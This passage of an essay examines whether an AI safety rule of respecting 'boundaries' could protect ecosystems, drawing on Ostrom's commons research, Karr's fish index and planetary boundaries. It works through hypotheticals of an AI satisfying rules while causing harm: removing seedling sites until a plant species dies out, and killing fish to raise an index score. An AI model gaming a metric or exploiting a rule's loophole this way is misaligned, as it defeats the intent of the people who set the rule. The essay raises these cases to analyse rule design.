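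Davidad meant the rule as a minimum, to be combined with separate goals such as clean water. A commenter under the compilation showed why people might need more than the rule. If an AI runs the whole economy until humans can no longer run it themselves, then stops maintaining the machines, people die even though the AI has crossed nobody's boundary. One reply was that if the AI had agreed to support people, stopping would be a kind of theft. That might cover humans but not plants, since nobody makes agreements with them.

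Suppose the last hundred plants of a species grow on a few damp ledges. An AI with a construction project leaves all of them alone. It cuts no roots, spreads no poison, and makes sure that light and water reach them as before. But it removes every site where one of their seedlings could grow, including the bare patches between the plants. Each year the hundred flower and shed seed. Gleason wrote that seeds that land in the wrong place lose their viability "and their history closes". Eventually the hundred plants die of old age and the species is extinct.

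The AI never crossed a plant's boundary. It also passes davidad's test, because a causal model of how each plant grows, flowers and sheds seed still predicts as well as before. Extending the rule from sentient beings to all living things makes no difference.

An individualist who thinks plants have interests can say that the AI wronged each of the hundred plants by frustrating its reproduction. Plants have seeds because seeds produced new plants in the past, so reproduction is a real goal by Cahen's standard. But many plants fail to reproduce. In a steady population, a plant that sheds thousands of seeds in its life leaves about one surviving offspring on average. A hundred dandelions hemmed in by a car park would be frustrated in the same way, but their species would survive. If extinction is worse than that, the plants' frustrated reproduction can't be the reason.

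It is hard to argue that the AI wronged the future members, the seedlings that would have grown, because they never exist. Feinberg defended the rights of future people, but he assumed that there would still be people in five hundred years. Someone who poisons a lake those people will drink from harms people who will exist, whereas removing the seedling sites leaves no later plants to harm. If merely possible seedlings had claims, every farmer who sowed a field with wheat would wrong the many poppies that could have grown there instead.

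The best individualist answer is that we should protect species for the sake of people. Feinberg thought we have duties to protect threatened species, and that we owe these duties to future human beings, because we are only looking after the planet for a while. He even allowed that saving a species could matter more than saving an individual animal. Duties to future people cover many of the cases people worry about. Future people may want a plant for medicine, for study or just to look at, and extinction takes that choice away from all of them.

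The protection is only as strong as the human interest, though. A drab plant with an equally useful close relative won't get much, and dried specimens and a genome sequence might satisfy most of the botanists. Part of the appeal of boundaries was that an AI could respect them without working out what anybody wants, but an AI that spares the seedling sites for future people has to estimate what those people will want, and it can't ask them.

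An individualist can accept all this and say that, apart from the loss to people, the end of the species wrongs nobody. That position is consistent, and anyone who disagrees ought to explain who or what the AI has wronged. But even an individualist who cares only about the loss to people can't rely on a boundary rule to prevent it, because all the damage happens on bare ground inside nobody's boundary.

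## The view that people must draw the boundary

An English parish ends where it does because of old decisions about which land paid tithes to which church. A village's fishing ground may stop at an imaginary line between two headlands, and a corporation contains whatever its founding documents put inside it. Nobody could discover these edges by studying soil or fish, yet most people think it wrong to ignore them. On the third view, people also set the edges of forests, reefs and crowds, so an AI should respect the lines they draw.

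### The case for agreed lines

There can be good reasons to respect a line even if its position is arbitrary. A country can choose to drive on the left or the right, but once it has chosen, driving on the other side is dangerous. Two fishing villages could have put the line between them a hundred metres further east, but once they have settled it, each plans around it, and anyone who crosses it to fish takes fish that somebody else was relying on.

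Supposedly natural boundaries require decisions too. Someone has to choose how much leakage is too much for a Markov blanket, and how strong a link must be for a heron to count as part of a pond's ecosystem. If people have to choose anyway, it seems better to choose openly, where those affected can object, than to hide the choice in a parameter.

Evan Miyazono argued along these lines in a comment on the 2024 dialogue *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*. He wrote that in some cases, such as the human body, people expect a single intuitive boundary. But property and the sovereignty of towns depend on culture, custom and local law, so someone has to choose among several possible boundaries. Accepting this has a practical advantage, because developers could build an AI to match the boundaries that the law already protects. Miyazono guessed that boundaries that can be discovered might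 be enough for preserving life, but he saw hard cases even there. He asked how much of a toxin he could give someone before it violated their boundary, and his examples ranged from the carbon dioxide in his breath to a little alcohol and then a lot.

A boundary that people agree on can also include things that lie outside any organism's own boundary. The hundred plants on their ledges died out because an AI took the bare ground where their seedlings could have grown. A nature reserve can include that ground along with the plants.

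### Ostrom's first principle

The best evidence that agreed boundaries are useful comes from research on shared pastures, forests and water. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that people who share such a resource will ruin it unless someone outside imposes a solution. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described communities that had avoided such ruin for centuries by making their own rules, including mountain villages in Switzerland and Japan and irrigation communities in Spain and the Philippines. She attributed their success to eight "design principles".

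The first is clearly defined boundaries. It must be clear which people or households may take things from the resource and where the resource ends.

Her first case was Törbel, a village of about 600 people in the Swiss canton of Valais. She relied on a study of the village by the anthropologist Robert Netting, which Haller notes had a major impact on the debate around her book. Families in Törbel own their gardens, grainfields and hay meadows privately, and hold the forests and the high summer pasture, called the alp, in common.

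On 1 February 1483 the residents of Törbel signed articles that set up an association to regulate the commons. Under these articles, an outsider who bought land in the village got no right to the alp or the timber, and existing members decided whether to admit newcomers. The village had recorded the edges of the common land by 1507. In 1517 it also limited its own citizens, who could send no more cows to the alp than they could feed through the winter. A family with hay for four cows could graze only four in summer, so it gained nothing by buying ten more in spring. A local official fined anyone who exceeded the limit and kept half the money.

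The limit was easy to enforce because somebody had to count the cows anyway. Herdsmen looked after all of them together, and each family's share of the summer's cheese depended on how many it had sent. Families also owed work on the alp, such as repairing corrals after avalanches, usually in proportion to their cattle. Netting reported in 1976 that Törbel still enforced the rule of 1517, and the land had stayed productive throughout. Törbel is not an exception, since some form of common property covers four-fifths of Switzerland's alpine territory and reports of overused meadows are rare.

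Ostrom argues that a boundary helps because, as long as nobody knows who may use a pasture, nobody knows for whom they are looking after it. In an invented example, ten households each spend a day manuring a shared pasture, and this adds grass worth three days' work to each of them. Each household comes out two days ahead. If twenty outside households graze there too, the extra grass, worth thirty days' work in all, is shared among thirty households, and each of the original ten gets back only the day it put in. They may not manure the pasture the next year. Anyone who expects outsiders to strip it also has good reason to take as much as possible now.

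Ostrom argued that keeping outsiders out isn't enough. On the closed alp, one household's day of manuring adds grass worth three days' work, but the household gets only a tenth of that. It would do better to stay at home while the other nine work. The ten households can also overgraze the pasture even if no outsiders use it. Most of her other principles deal with problems inside the group, for example by having members watch each other and by setting a small fine for a first offense.

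The communities she studied had different rules for who counted as a member. Buying land in Törbel gave no right to the commons, whereas in Valencia the right to irrigation water went with the land. In the Japanese villages the right belonged to the household, however many people lived in it, and a household couldn't split in two without the village's permission. Each arrangement lasted for centuries, which suggests that having a settled membership rule mattered more than which rule a community chose.

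These lines are conventions, but they work rather like membranes. The villagers of Törbel drew their own boundary and maintain it by meeting and voting. It also works as a filter, letting in local cows and keeping out strangers' cows. In these respects it is more like a membrane than the edges of most forests are, though it belongs to the village and not to the grass.

People also have to agree on what a boundary keeps out. In her chapter for Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), Ostrom separated five rights that are easy to lump together as ownership: to enter, to harvest, to manage, to exclude others and to sell. A walker with a day permit may enter a state forest but usually may not pick the mushrooms. The chapter also describes Edella Schlager's comparison of inshore fisheries. Fishers who could exclude others were better at keeping intruders out and invested more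 in regulating the fishery, while the right to sell mattered less than economists had claimed. So an AI at the edge of a forest would need to know which of these rights it had, as well as where the edge was.

### Testing the principle

Ostrom called her list speculative and did not claim that any principle on it was necessary. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, checked the list against 91 later studies. Two coders scored each study from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive), using the lower score when they disagreed, and the average was 3.73. Studies with field evidence mostly supported the principles, and most of the opposition came from nine purely theoretical studies.

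The same team coded 77 cases for whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term and whether each principle was present. They coded the two halves of the first principle separately, because a group can know exactly who its members are and still be vague about where its land ends. Some case studies didn't give enough information, so the totals below differ.

| | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
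|---|---|---|---|
| Clear who may use the resource | 31 | 8 | 79% |
| Unclear who may use it | 2 | 22 | 8% |
| Clear where the resource ends | 22 | 9 | 71% |
| Unclear where it ends | 4 | 7 | 36% |

Success was linked much more to a clear line around the people than to one around the resource. This is encouraging for forests and reefs, whose edges are hard to find. A community that can't say exactly where its forest stops may still look after it well if everybody knows who is allowed to cut wood. But the figures don't establish cause. People who already trust each other may find it easier both to agree on a list of members and to look after a forest. The last row is also based on only eleven cases.

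Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, re-examined 69 of these cases, covering irrigation, fisheries and forests. They used three coders per case and a stricter definition of success, which also required an absence of conflict and mistrust. In their coding, 60 of the 69 cases had clear resource boundaries. Since 30 of the 69 had failed, at least 21 of the failures must have had clear boundaries. No single principle was enough for success. The team split three of the principles in two, making eleven, and successful cases had 8.7 of them on average, compared with 4.3 for failures. Successful cases differed most from failures in having rules that suited local conditions and benefits in proportion to people's contributions. Clear membership seemed to matter most where the resource moves, as tuna do.

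### Herders without fences

Baggio and colleagues didn't cover herding, where critics of the principle have their best evidence. In dry country, rain falls in different places each year, and herders survive by taking their animals to wherever grass has come up. A firm boundary could keep a family from reaching that grass.

*Open property and complex mosaics* (Robinson, 2019) describes the anthropologist Mark Moritz's explanation of how some herders manage without boundaries. In these societies, Moritz wrote, "open access is the rule", and any herder may graze anywhere without asking. Herders share news about where the grass is and who is already there. A latecomer who finds a pasture occupied moves on, so the herds spread out roughly in proportion to the grass without anyone directing them.

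Moritz, Behnke and colleagues compared eight more or less open systems in *Emergent sustainability in open property regimes* (2018) to work out when this can last. The university's press release, *People can sustainably share resources, under some conditions* (2018), lists low population density, low market value, resources that vary from place to place, and an ethos of sharing. *Open Property Regimes as Complex Adaptive Systems*, the School for Advanced Research's summary of the seminar behind the paper, reports signs that some fisheries and foraging societies work similarly. Other critics describe boundaries that exist but are blurred. Kenneth Ruddle, for example, pointed out that a group's rights to a resource can fade with distance.

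Cox and colleagues reply that several of these critics want to make boundaries more fluid rather than abolish them. Robinson's account of the Borana, herders in southern Ethiopia and northern Kenya, narrows the disagreement further. Traditionally, Borana clans had strong, clear rights to their deep, hand-dug wells. Groups of camps enclosed small pastures for their milk herds and rarely let anyone else in. They kept the larger pastures nearby mainly for their own animals but could open them to others in a drought. The pastures for animals not giving milk were open to practically everyone.

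Robinson's explanation is scarcity. If there is only one place with water, a herder who finds it occupied can't move on to another. Ostrom's reasoning also fits. A well takes a huge amount of labour to dig, and few people would do that for strangers, whereas rain waters a distant pasture without anyone's work.

Tighter groups do seem to help some herders. Hausner, Fauchald and Jernsletten (2012), in *Community-Based Management*, found that Sámi reindeer herders in Norway managed small winter pastures shared by few groups more sustainably than large ones. Groups whose members stayed together through the year also did better. Being small and stable isn't quite the same as having clear boundaries, though.

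Ostrom's principle therefore looks sound where people put work into a resource or compete for something scarce, but not as a rule for all land. *Transcending Landscapes* reports that governments and conservation groups in parts of Africa have set up herding commons, some directly inspired by her principles. Robinson points to cases where attempts to impose clear boundaries broke up rangelands and contributed to conflict.

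### Who draws the line, and what gets left out

People who draw a boundary can draw it to suit themselves. The people who signed Törbel's articles already had rights in the commons, and they kept the power to refuse everyone else. Ostrom's third principle, that most people affected by the rules should be able to help change them, offers some protection, but it was written for users, and the neighbours whom the boundary excludes get no vote on it. Cox and colleagues also mention critics who worry that powerful locals or outside officials will take over such arrangements while keeping their outward form.

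An AI that respected agreed boundaries would respect unfair ones too, and its owner would have a reason to get inconvenient ones moved. A company that wanted to fell a protected wood could persuade the council to redraw the reserve, and its AI could then enter the wood without crossing a boundary. A defender of the view can answer that an AI that ignored every boundary it judged unfair would be deciding for itself who owns what, which is worse. That is a good reason not to let the AI draw boundaries, but it doesn't help the people harmed by unfair ones.

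Unwritten boundaries are a separate problem. In her 2009 chapter, Ostrom complained that policy analysts often overlook commons run by their own users, assuming that there is no property system without legal documents. Conservation policies have then imposed central control on indigenous peoples, in some cases increasing the destruction of delicate ecosystems. An AI built to respect only legally protected boundaries could repeat the mistake. For example, it could cover the open pastures of the Borana with solar panels if they appeared in no land registry.

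The Borana could at least tell a surveyor which pastures they use. A place that nobody uses has no one to point out its limits, although some statutes now define rivers and animal populations. Törbel's villagers also had a practical reason to look after the grass, because their cows ate it. Nobody has such a reason to look after a drab plant on ledges that nobody visits, so it will get a boundary only if someone cares enough to draw one.

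## The view that conditions should be protected instead of boundaries

On the fourth view, an AI should keep measured conditions in forests, reefs and perhaps whole societies on the safe side of a threshold, without having to draw boundaries around these systems. A town can keep its river fit for trout this way. It measures the water's oxygen and temperature and acts when either gets close to a level that trout can't survive, and it doesn't need to decide whether the river includes its floodplain.

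Davidad moved toward this view when he conceded that a safety plan would need clean water as a separate goal. But somebody has to decide what to measure, and clean water is a poor choice if the aim is to protect what lives in it.

### Twelve measures of a stream

In the 1970s American regulators judged rivers mainly by chemistry, with a limit for each pollutant. In *Assessment of Biotic Integrity Using Fish Communities* (1981), the ecologist James Karr argued that chemical tests missed a lot of damage. Straightening a stream or taking half its water can ruin it for fish without changing the test results, and a short spill can pass between two inspections. Karr proposed counting the fish instead, because they are in the water the whole time.

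He wanted to measure "biotic integrity", roughly a stream's ability to support the kind of animal community found in an undisturbed stream in the region. A crew catches the fish along a representative stretch (about 100 metres for a small stream), and a biologist grades the catch on twelve measures. Seven concern which species are present, and five concern numbers, diet and disease. A catch scores 5 on a measure if it is close to what the biologist would expect without human disturbance, 3 if it falls somewhat short and 1 if it falls far short.

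Totals therefore run from 12 to 60. Karr suggested 57 and above for "excellent", 39 to 44 for "fair" and 28 to 35 for "poor", and left gaps between the classes for doubtful cases.

Diet is a useful sign because disturbance tends to reduce the insects and other small animals that specialist fish eat, so fish that eat almost anything take over. Karr thought a catch was good on this measure if omnivores made up less than 20% of it, and badly degraded if they made up more than 45%.

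He gave the same total to Wertz Woods, a short wooded stretch of a small stream in Indiana farmland, and to a station on the Fox River, a larger river near Chicago.

| Measure | Wertz Woods | Score | Fox River | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 9 | 5 | 14 | 3 |
| Species sensitive to disturbance | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Darter species | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Sucker species | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Sunfish species, except green sunfish | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
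| Green sunfish (a very hardy species) | 0% | 5 | 9% | 3 |
| Hybrids | 0% | 5 | few or none | 5 |
| Fish caught | 122 | 5 | 106 | 5 |
| Omnivores | 16% | 5 | 25% | 3 |
| Insect-eating minnows | 66% | 5 | 19% | 3 |
| Top predators | 0% | 1 | 1% | 3 |
| Diseased or deformed fish | 0% | 5 | 0% | 5 |
| **Total** | | **44** | | **44** |

The fish at Wertz Woods eat roughly what they should, but the sensitive species and the top predators are missing. The Fox River station still has sensitive species, but omnivores and green sunfish are moving in. The two places probably need different remedies, which nobody could work out from the number 44 alone.

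The scores also depend heavily on what the biologist expects to find. Nine species were enough for full marks at Wertz Woods, while sixteen species in a small stream near Chicago scored only 3. Karr called the choice of baseline a key problem because undisturbed streams differ so much and because, in many parts of North America, it was hard to find any stream with an excellent fish community.

In 1993, the ecological risk assessor Glenn Suter criticized composite indexes in general because of such problems. A reader who sees only the total can't tell what produced it, and a good mark on one measure can hide a bad one on another. The total also has no real unit. Unlike a count of nine species or 122 fish, a score of 44 isn't a quantity of anything in the stream. Suter thought it better to assess the particular things people want to protect, and he objected to talk of ecosystem "health" because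 ecosystems are not organisms.

Karr anticipated some of this. He admitted assigning the values 1, 3 and 5 arbitrarily, and he wanted biologists to use the total only as a summary, alongside the twelve measures. He hesitated to publish the ranges for each class in case people accepted them uncritically. This approach works as long as a competent biologist is reading the numbers, but an AI instructed to raise the total might be less careful.

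An AI could raise a stream's score by killing fish. At another of Karr's sites, Station 6 on Black Creek, the catch was 63 fish, made up of 36 omnivores and 27 insect-eating minnows, and the site scored 32, or "poor". If an AI netted and killed 30 of the omnivores, 6 would remain among 33 fish. Omnivores would then make up 18% of the fish, so the omnivore score would rise from 1 to 5. The smaller catch might lower the score for number of fish by two points, but the total would still rise to 34, with about half as many fish in the stream.

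### Whether integrity is real

A deeper objection is that these indexes measure something that doesn't exist. *Ecosystem integrity is neither real nor valuable* (Rohwer and Marris, 2021) argues that ecosystems can't have integrity because their species and connections change too much. Even species that evolved together are together only briefly on a geological timescale. An ecosystem looks whole to us because our lives are short and our records don't go back far. Rohwer and Marris think people who talk about integrity usually care about diversity, complexity or a landscape they love, and would do better to name those values directly.

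Karr and two colleagues replied in *Ecological integrity is both real and valuable* (2022), pointing to four decades of work that had produced effective ways to monitor and assess living systems. Marris and Rohwer answered in *The concept of ecological integrity may have been useful* (2022) that a concept can be useful without referring to anything real or anything that matters morally.

Marris and Rohwer seem right on that narrow point. The consumer price index is useful even though no household buys the average basket, but that gives nobody a reason to care about the index for its own sake. Still, their criticism does little to weaken the view that an AI should protect conditions. If people care about sensitive fish and clean gravel, an AI can keep both above a chosen level whether or not they add up to something called integrity. Dropping the total might even be safer, since an AI that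 has to protect each measure separately can't make up for a lost species by killing omnivores.

Ecosystem boundaries are harder to eliminate. Davis (2024), a philosophy thesis on the concepts that conservation scientists use, argues that any measure of an ecosystem's health depends on two value judgements: which class of ecosystems to compare it with, and what counts as still being the same ecosystem. A lake that silts up and becomes a marsh may score badly as a lake and very well as a marsh. So a threshold rule doesn't need a line on the map, but it still requires a decision about what kind of thing is there and how much it may change.

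Biologists have mostly made these decisions region by region. By the early 1990s, according to Karr's later paper *Biological integrity*, people were using the fish index widely in North America and building similar ones for other groups of water animals. Karr had designed his version for small, warm streams in Illinois and Indiana, as the US Environmental Protection Agency's introduction to the index notes, so it needed rebuilding elsewhere. *Development of a Multimetric Index for Assessing the Biological Condition of the Ohio River* describes one such effort. The team tested 55 measures and kept 13, only two of them unchanged from Karr's list. They selected measures that met a scientific test, responding predictably to disturbances such as effluent and murky water, or that reflected "desirable features" of the river, which depend on what people want from it.

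Governments have adopted the idea too. The Kunming-Montreal framework, a 2022 global agreement on biodiversity, makes ecosystems of high integrity central to its first target. The convention behind the framework defines integrity as an ecosystem's capacity to keep its structure, species and functioning within their natural range of variation. The Wildlife Conservation Society's *Ecosystem Integrity* describes two ways to measure it. Scientists can study the ecosystem itself or estimate its condition from human activities known to degrade it.

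### Nine limits for the planet

The same approach works on a much larger scale. In *Planetary Boundaries*, Rockström, Steffen and colleagues (2009) identified nine processes that help keep the Earth as it has been for roughly the last 10,000 years, the period in which people took up farming and built cities. They chose this period as their reference because civilisation depends on its conditions, and they called the range of conditions they wanted to preserve a "safe operating space for humanity".

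Scientists set a planetary boundary in three steps. They first choose a control variable, a measurable quantity that tracks the process, such as the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. They then estimate where a threshold lies. The estimate is a range called the zone of uncertainty, which for carbon dioxide ran from 350 to 550 parts per million (ppm) in 2009. Finally, they put the boundary at the cautious end of the range, which for carbon dioxide was 350 ppm. Rockström and colleagues wrote that a threshold is a feature of the Earth, whereas a planetary boundary is a "human-determined" value that depends on how much risk people are willing to take.

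*Planetary Health Check 2025* (Sakschewski, Caesar et al., 2025) lists current versions of the nine limits. The table gives one control variable for each process, though several have two.

| Process | What scientists measure | Limit | Value in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | carbon dioxide in the air | 350 ppm | 423 ppm |
| Biosphere integrity | extinctions per million species per year | 10 | at least 100 |
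| Land use | share of original forest still standing | 75% | 59% |
| Fresh water | share of land with disturbed streamflow | 12.9% | 22.6% |
| Nutrients | nitrogen fixed for farming, million tonnes a year | 62 | 165 |
| New substances | share of synthetic chemicals released without adequate testing | 0% | above the limit |
| Ocean acidification | aragonite saturation of surface water | 2.86 | 2.84 |
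| Aerosols | difference in haze between the two hemispheres | 0.10 | 0.063 |
| Ozone layer | ozone in the stratosphere, Dobson units | 277 | 285.7 |

Ocean acidification is a good one to work through. Corals and many shelled animals build with aragonite, a form of calcium carbonate. The saturation state, written Ω, measures how readily it forms in seawater, and below 1 it tends to dissolve. The sea becomes more acidic as it absorbs carbon dioxide, and Ω falls. The rule since 2009 has been to keep the global average at 80% or more of its preindustrial value. Sakschewski and colleagues put that value at 3.57, so

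$$\Omega_{\text{limit}} = 0.8 \times 3.57 \approx 2.86$$

The measured average was 2.84, so they announced that the world had crossed this limit for the first time. They set a second limit at 2.75, beyond which they consider the risk high.

Corals don't undergo any particular change at the limit of 2.86. Some shells already show damage, particularly in polar and coastal waters, while other animals may cope for longer. If the preindustrial baseline had been 3.55 instead of 3.57, the limit would have been 2.84, and the ocean would have been exactly on it. Sakschewski and colleagues had just raised their estimate of the baseline, which tightened the limit. The trend is real and its cause is well understood, but the date of the crossing depends partly on how the limit is calculated.

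In 2009 Rockström and colleagues counted three planetary boundaries crossed. The count had reached six by the time of *Ecology, ethology, and evolution in the Anthropocene* and seven in 2025. It is still seven in the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's latest yearly assessment, *Planetary Health Check* (2026). Sangomla (2026), in *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*, reports that four of the seven are in the high-risk zone: climate, biosphere integrity, nutrients and new substances. Only aerosols and ozone remain within their limits.

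In 2025 Sakschewski and colleagues estimated that people were taking up 30% of the plant growth that would have occurred in preindustrial times. Globaïa's *A Living Planet* (2026), an online companion to the new assessment, gives 21%. The lower figure doesn't mean that people took almost a third less in a year. Globaïa's *Planetary Boundaries* (2026) explains that each edition uses its own definitions, so a reading can move "because the science moved rather than because the planet did". An AI that had to keep such readings at safe levels could therefore find that its duties had suddenly changed because of a revised definition.

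Averages can also hide a polluted region behind cleaner ones. The global figure for aerosols, which compares the two hemispheres, is within its limit, but Sangomla notes that pollution has crossed regional limits in places such as South Asia. This problem resembles Suter's complaint about composite indexes.

A planetary boundary is a limit on a measured quantity, such as 350 ppm of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Unlike a membrane, it has no inside or outside, nothing passes through it, and the Earth doesn't build or repair it. Whether living things help to keep the planet's conditions steady is a separate question. A burglar crosses a household's boundary at a particular time and place, but billions of people together pushed carbon dioxide past 350 ppm, and no single car journey did it.

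The nine limits also depend on each other. Rockström and colleagues set each one assuming that people would respect all the others. Seven have been crossed, so staying just inside one of the other two may be riskier than it looks.

### Whether biodiversity has a global threshold

Some parts of the Earth seem to have thresholds. As an ice sheet melts, its surface sinks into warmer air, which makes it melt faster. It is much less clear that the world's living things as a whole have a point beyond which they suddenly collapse.

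The ecologist Barry Brook and colleagues argued in 2013 that ecosystems on land probably don't have a global tipping point. A global collapse would require either that ecosystems on different continents be so closely connected that trouble in one spread to the others, or that every region face the same pressure and respond in the same way. They thought that neither condition generally holds.

Their reasoning can be illustrated with a hundred imaginary lakes, each of which turns abruptly from clear to murky at some level of fertiliser runoff. If the lakes' thresholds are spread evenly from 1 to 100 units, every extra unit of runoff turns one more lake murky, and the number of clear lakes falls in a straight line. The lakes as a group then have no threshold, even though each lake does. If all the lakes turn at 50 units instead, the group does have a threshold, because a hundred lakes are clear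 at 49 units and none at 50.

José Montoya, Ian Donohue and Stuart Pimm went further in 2018, arguing that the proposed limit for biodiversity had no sound evidence behind it and could do harm, because policymakers might take it as permission to go on losing species until they reached it. Rockström and colleagues replied that the critics had misunderstood the framework. They said it didn't depend on a global tipping point for biodiversity and wasn't an invitation to use up the space below a limit.

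The reply fairly describes what they had proposed. In their 2009 paper, they say that some processes, such as land use, have no known threshold on a global scale. For these they set the limit at a distance from a level that seems dangerous. A limit like this can be sensible, just as speed limits save lives even though there is no speed at which car crashes suddenly begin.

The worry about permission remains, though. The limit is ten extinctions per million species per year. If the Earth has about eight million species, a common estimate, the world could lose eighty every year and still be within the limit. The plant with a hundred survivors on a few damp ledges could be one of them. Driving at 30 miles an hour usually harms nobody, but each of those extinctions is a permanent loss.

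Scientists can set limits even when they can't find a threshold. In November 2026 Su, Rockström and colleagues proposed limits for the frozen parts of the Earth, based on how much each part varied during roughly the last 10,000 years. Globaïa's dashboard gives their limit for sea ice as 19.8 million square kilometres, against an actual area of 16.5 million in 2024. This method avoids guessing where disaster begins, but somebody has to justify treating that period's range as the right one. That choice is easy to defend for people who depend on farms and coastal cities, but harder to defend for a lichen that did well in the ice age.

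### Thresholds for what AI does to society

*Silicon Boundaries*, a recent programme run by the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group with Theia Finance Labs, applies the same idea to the effects of AI. It starts from the claim that societies, like ecosystems, need certain conditions to function, such as trust between people, working institutions and reasonable health. A silicon boundary is the point at which the use of AI starts to erode one of these conditions, so that it does more harm than good and pushes society towards instability.

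The first version lists 45 boundaries in nine categories, ranging from shared reality and social cohesion to financial stability and the environment. The programme is aimed mainly at investors and sets out four scenarios. In "Goldilocks", society and AI investments both do well. In "Luddite", a backlash spares society but hurts the investments. In "Gilded Cage", AI spreads and does serious harm, leaving a two-tier economy. In "Icarus", AI does harm and investors also lose money.

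This approach could be promising for crowds and online communities, because an AI wouldn't need to know who belongs to a community to avoid damaging the trust in it. But it is still mostly a plan. The Oxford Sustainable Finance Group says it is still defining workable thresholds and developing indicators, and social trust does not yet have a threshold like the 350 ppm limit for carbon dioxide.

The programme also stresses that its thresholds can move. Better regulation, training and institutions would let a society absorb more AI safely, and weaker safeguards would let it absorb less. It contrasts this with climate change, where "the physics does not negotiate". That contrast is overstated, since governments negotiated the 1.5 °C limit it gives as an example, and Rockström and colleagues set their limits by judging how much risk was acceptable. Still, movable thresholds create a temptation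 that physical ones don't, because a company whose product was damaging trust could argue that society should adapt and raise the limit.

A more basic problem is that the definition combines the point where harm exceeds benefit with a tipping point, and the two need not coincide. If AI brings a town benefits worth £10 million a year and does £11 million of harm, the harm exceeds the benefit, but the town may carry on much as before. Conversely, AI-written posts could destroy a small forum for people with a rare disease, and a threshold based on overall harm and benefit would allow this if the benefits to everyone else remained far larger than the loss.

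### What each rule lets through

Thresholds generally allow harm to individuals as long as the total stays high enough. If a wood has ten thousand oaks and the threshold is nine thousand, an AI may fell a thousand of them, whereas a boundary rule that covered trees would forbid cutting any. Few people would accept such a threshold for humans. An AI that had to keep a country's average health above some level could meet its target while letting a few patients die, or even by killing them.

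In other cases the boundary rule is less strict. It lets an AI divert the river above a forest, or take the bare ground where the hundred plants' seedlings could have grown. A minimum flow for the river would prevent the diversion, and a minimum number of young plants would prevent the loss of the bare ground years before the old plants died. But somebody has to choose that measure for that plant, and a drab plant that nobody has thought to fence off may not get a threshold either.

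Threshold rules can also stop damage that builds up from many small acts. Suppose a river carries 100 units of water, the fish need 60, and twenty AIs each want to take 3. After thirteen have done so, 61 units remain. The fourteenth would bring the river down to 58, so the rule forbids it to take the same amount. That protects the fish, but it rewards whoever gets there first. The villagers of Törbel avoided this problem by giving each family a share of the summer grazing, so a workable threshold may need the kind of agreement that the third view recommends.

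Consent can make it acceptable to cross someone's boundary, but it doesn't change where a threshold lies. If every farmer along the river agrees to drain it, draining it violates none of their boundaries but still crosses the threshold.

For AI safety, the biggest difference is probably that an AI can always obey a boundary rule by doing nothing, but doing nothing breaks a rule to keep conditions safe if they are already unsafe. Taken literally, an instruction to bring the nitrogen used in farming back within its limit would have an AI cut it by more than 60%, from 165 million tonnes a year to 62 million, whatever farmers thought. A weaker rule that told the AI only not to make things worse itself would be much less alarming, but it would not reduce nitrogen use.

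Davidad's plan combined the two kinds of rule, with boundaries as constraints and a few conditions, including sustenance, as goals. Closing a fertiliser factory would not breach the boundary of anyone's body, so only the goal of sustenance would count against it. But the limit on nitrogen can conflict with the need for food, and neither threshold determines how much of one to give up for the other.

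## Do communities of plants and animals have edges?

The four views disagree partly about facts, and the most basic disagreement is over whether a community has an edge at all. Ecologists can check this on a high mountain, where oak may give way to pine, pine to spruce, and spruce to open tundra. If Clements was right to compare a community to an organism, many species should reach their upper or lower limits together, in transition zones called ecotones. If Gleason was right that each species grows wherever it can arrive and survive, the limits should be spread all the way up the mountain.

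### Whittaker in the Smoky Mountains

Robert Whittaker (1920–1980) did the most famous study of this kind. The botany department at the University of Illinois turned him down because he had studied too little botany (Westman, Peet and Likens, *Robert H. Whittaker*, 1990), so he enrolled in zoology. He went to the Great Smoky Mountains of Tennessee to study the insects that live on leaves. His preliminary survey of the plants grew until it filled the whole thesis (Nicolson, *Robert Harding Whittaker and the Individualistic Hypothesis*, 2016). He expected to find groups of species that had adapted to each other and therefore became common and rare together.

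At the time, most botanists identified communities by eye before sampling typical examples of each, which made it hard to discover that the communities didn't exist. Whittaker spread his plots over the mountains without deciding beforehand what types of vegetation existed. He counted the trees in each plot and drew a curve for each species, showing how its abundance changed from low ground to high or from damp valleys to dry ridges. He called this gradient analysis. If species form distinct communities, the curves for species in the same community should rise and fall together.

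The species mostly didn't rise and fall together. Each became more common up to some point and then rarer, and their peaks lay at different places. Whittaker gave up his own hypothesis and accepted Gleason's. He finished his thesis in 1948 but didn't publish the full study until 1956, after a long struggle with hostile reviewers.

*Ecology or mythology?* (Wilson, Agnew and Sykes, 2004) describes serious weaknesses in the study. Whittaker had no measurements of soil moisture. Instead he sorted the trees into four classes, from 0 for species of damp valleys to 3 for species of dry ridges, and gave each plot the average score of its trees. A plot with 60 trees of class 0, 30 of class 1 and 10 of class 3 would score (0 + 30 + 30)/100, or 0.6. He therefore ordered the plots by their trees, then used that order to describe the trees. A plot with a mixture of valley and ridge species automatically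 gets a score in the middle, so the method partly builds in the gradual change it was supposed to test.

Wilson and colleagues also compared some of Whittaker's smooth curves with the data and found far more scatter than the curves suggest. Textbooks reprinted the curves for decades without a warning, and a few, including his own, described them as "actual distributions". His results for elevation are more reliable than those for moisture, because a plot's elevation doesn't have to be inferred from its trees, but he chose the plots subjectively in both cases.

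Later work in the same mountains gives him some support. Busing, White and MacKenzie (1993), in *Gradient analysis of old spruce—fir forests of the Great Smoky Mountains*, used plots that surveyors recorded in the 1930s. In 24% of the plots, spruce and fir made up 30% to 70% of the total cross-sectional area of the trunks. So many mixed plots would be surprising if the spruce–fir forest had an abrupt edge.

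### Why ecologists changed their minds

Whittaker's conclusion also caught on because other people were reaching it. At the University of Wisconsin, John Curtis and his students had found a way to survey several woods in a day, and soon had data on far more woods than earlier botanists. Nicolson describes in *Towards establishing ecology as a science instead of an art* (2001) how Robert McIntosh, one of those students, marked the quantity of each kind of tree on plastic strips and shuffled them to get the smoothest curves he could. The woods formed a continuous series from black oak to sugar maple, with no separate types.

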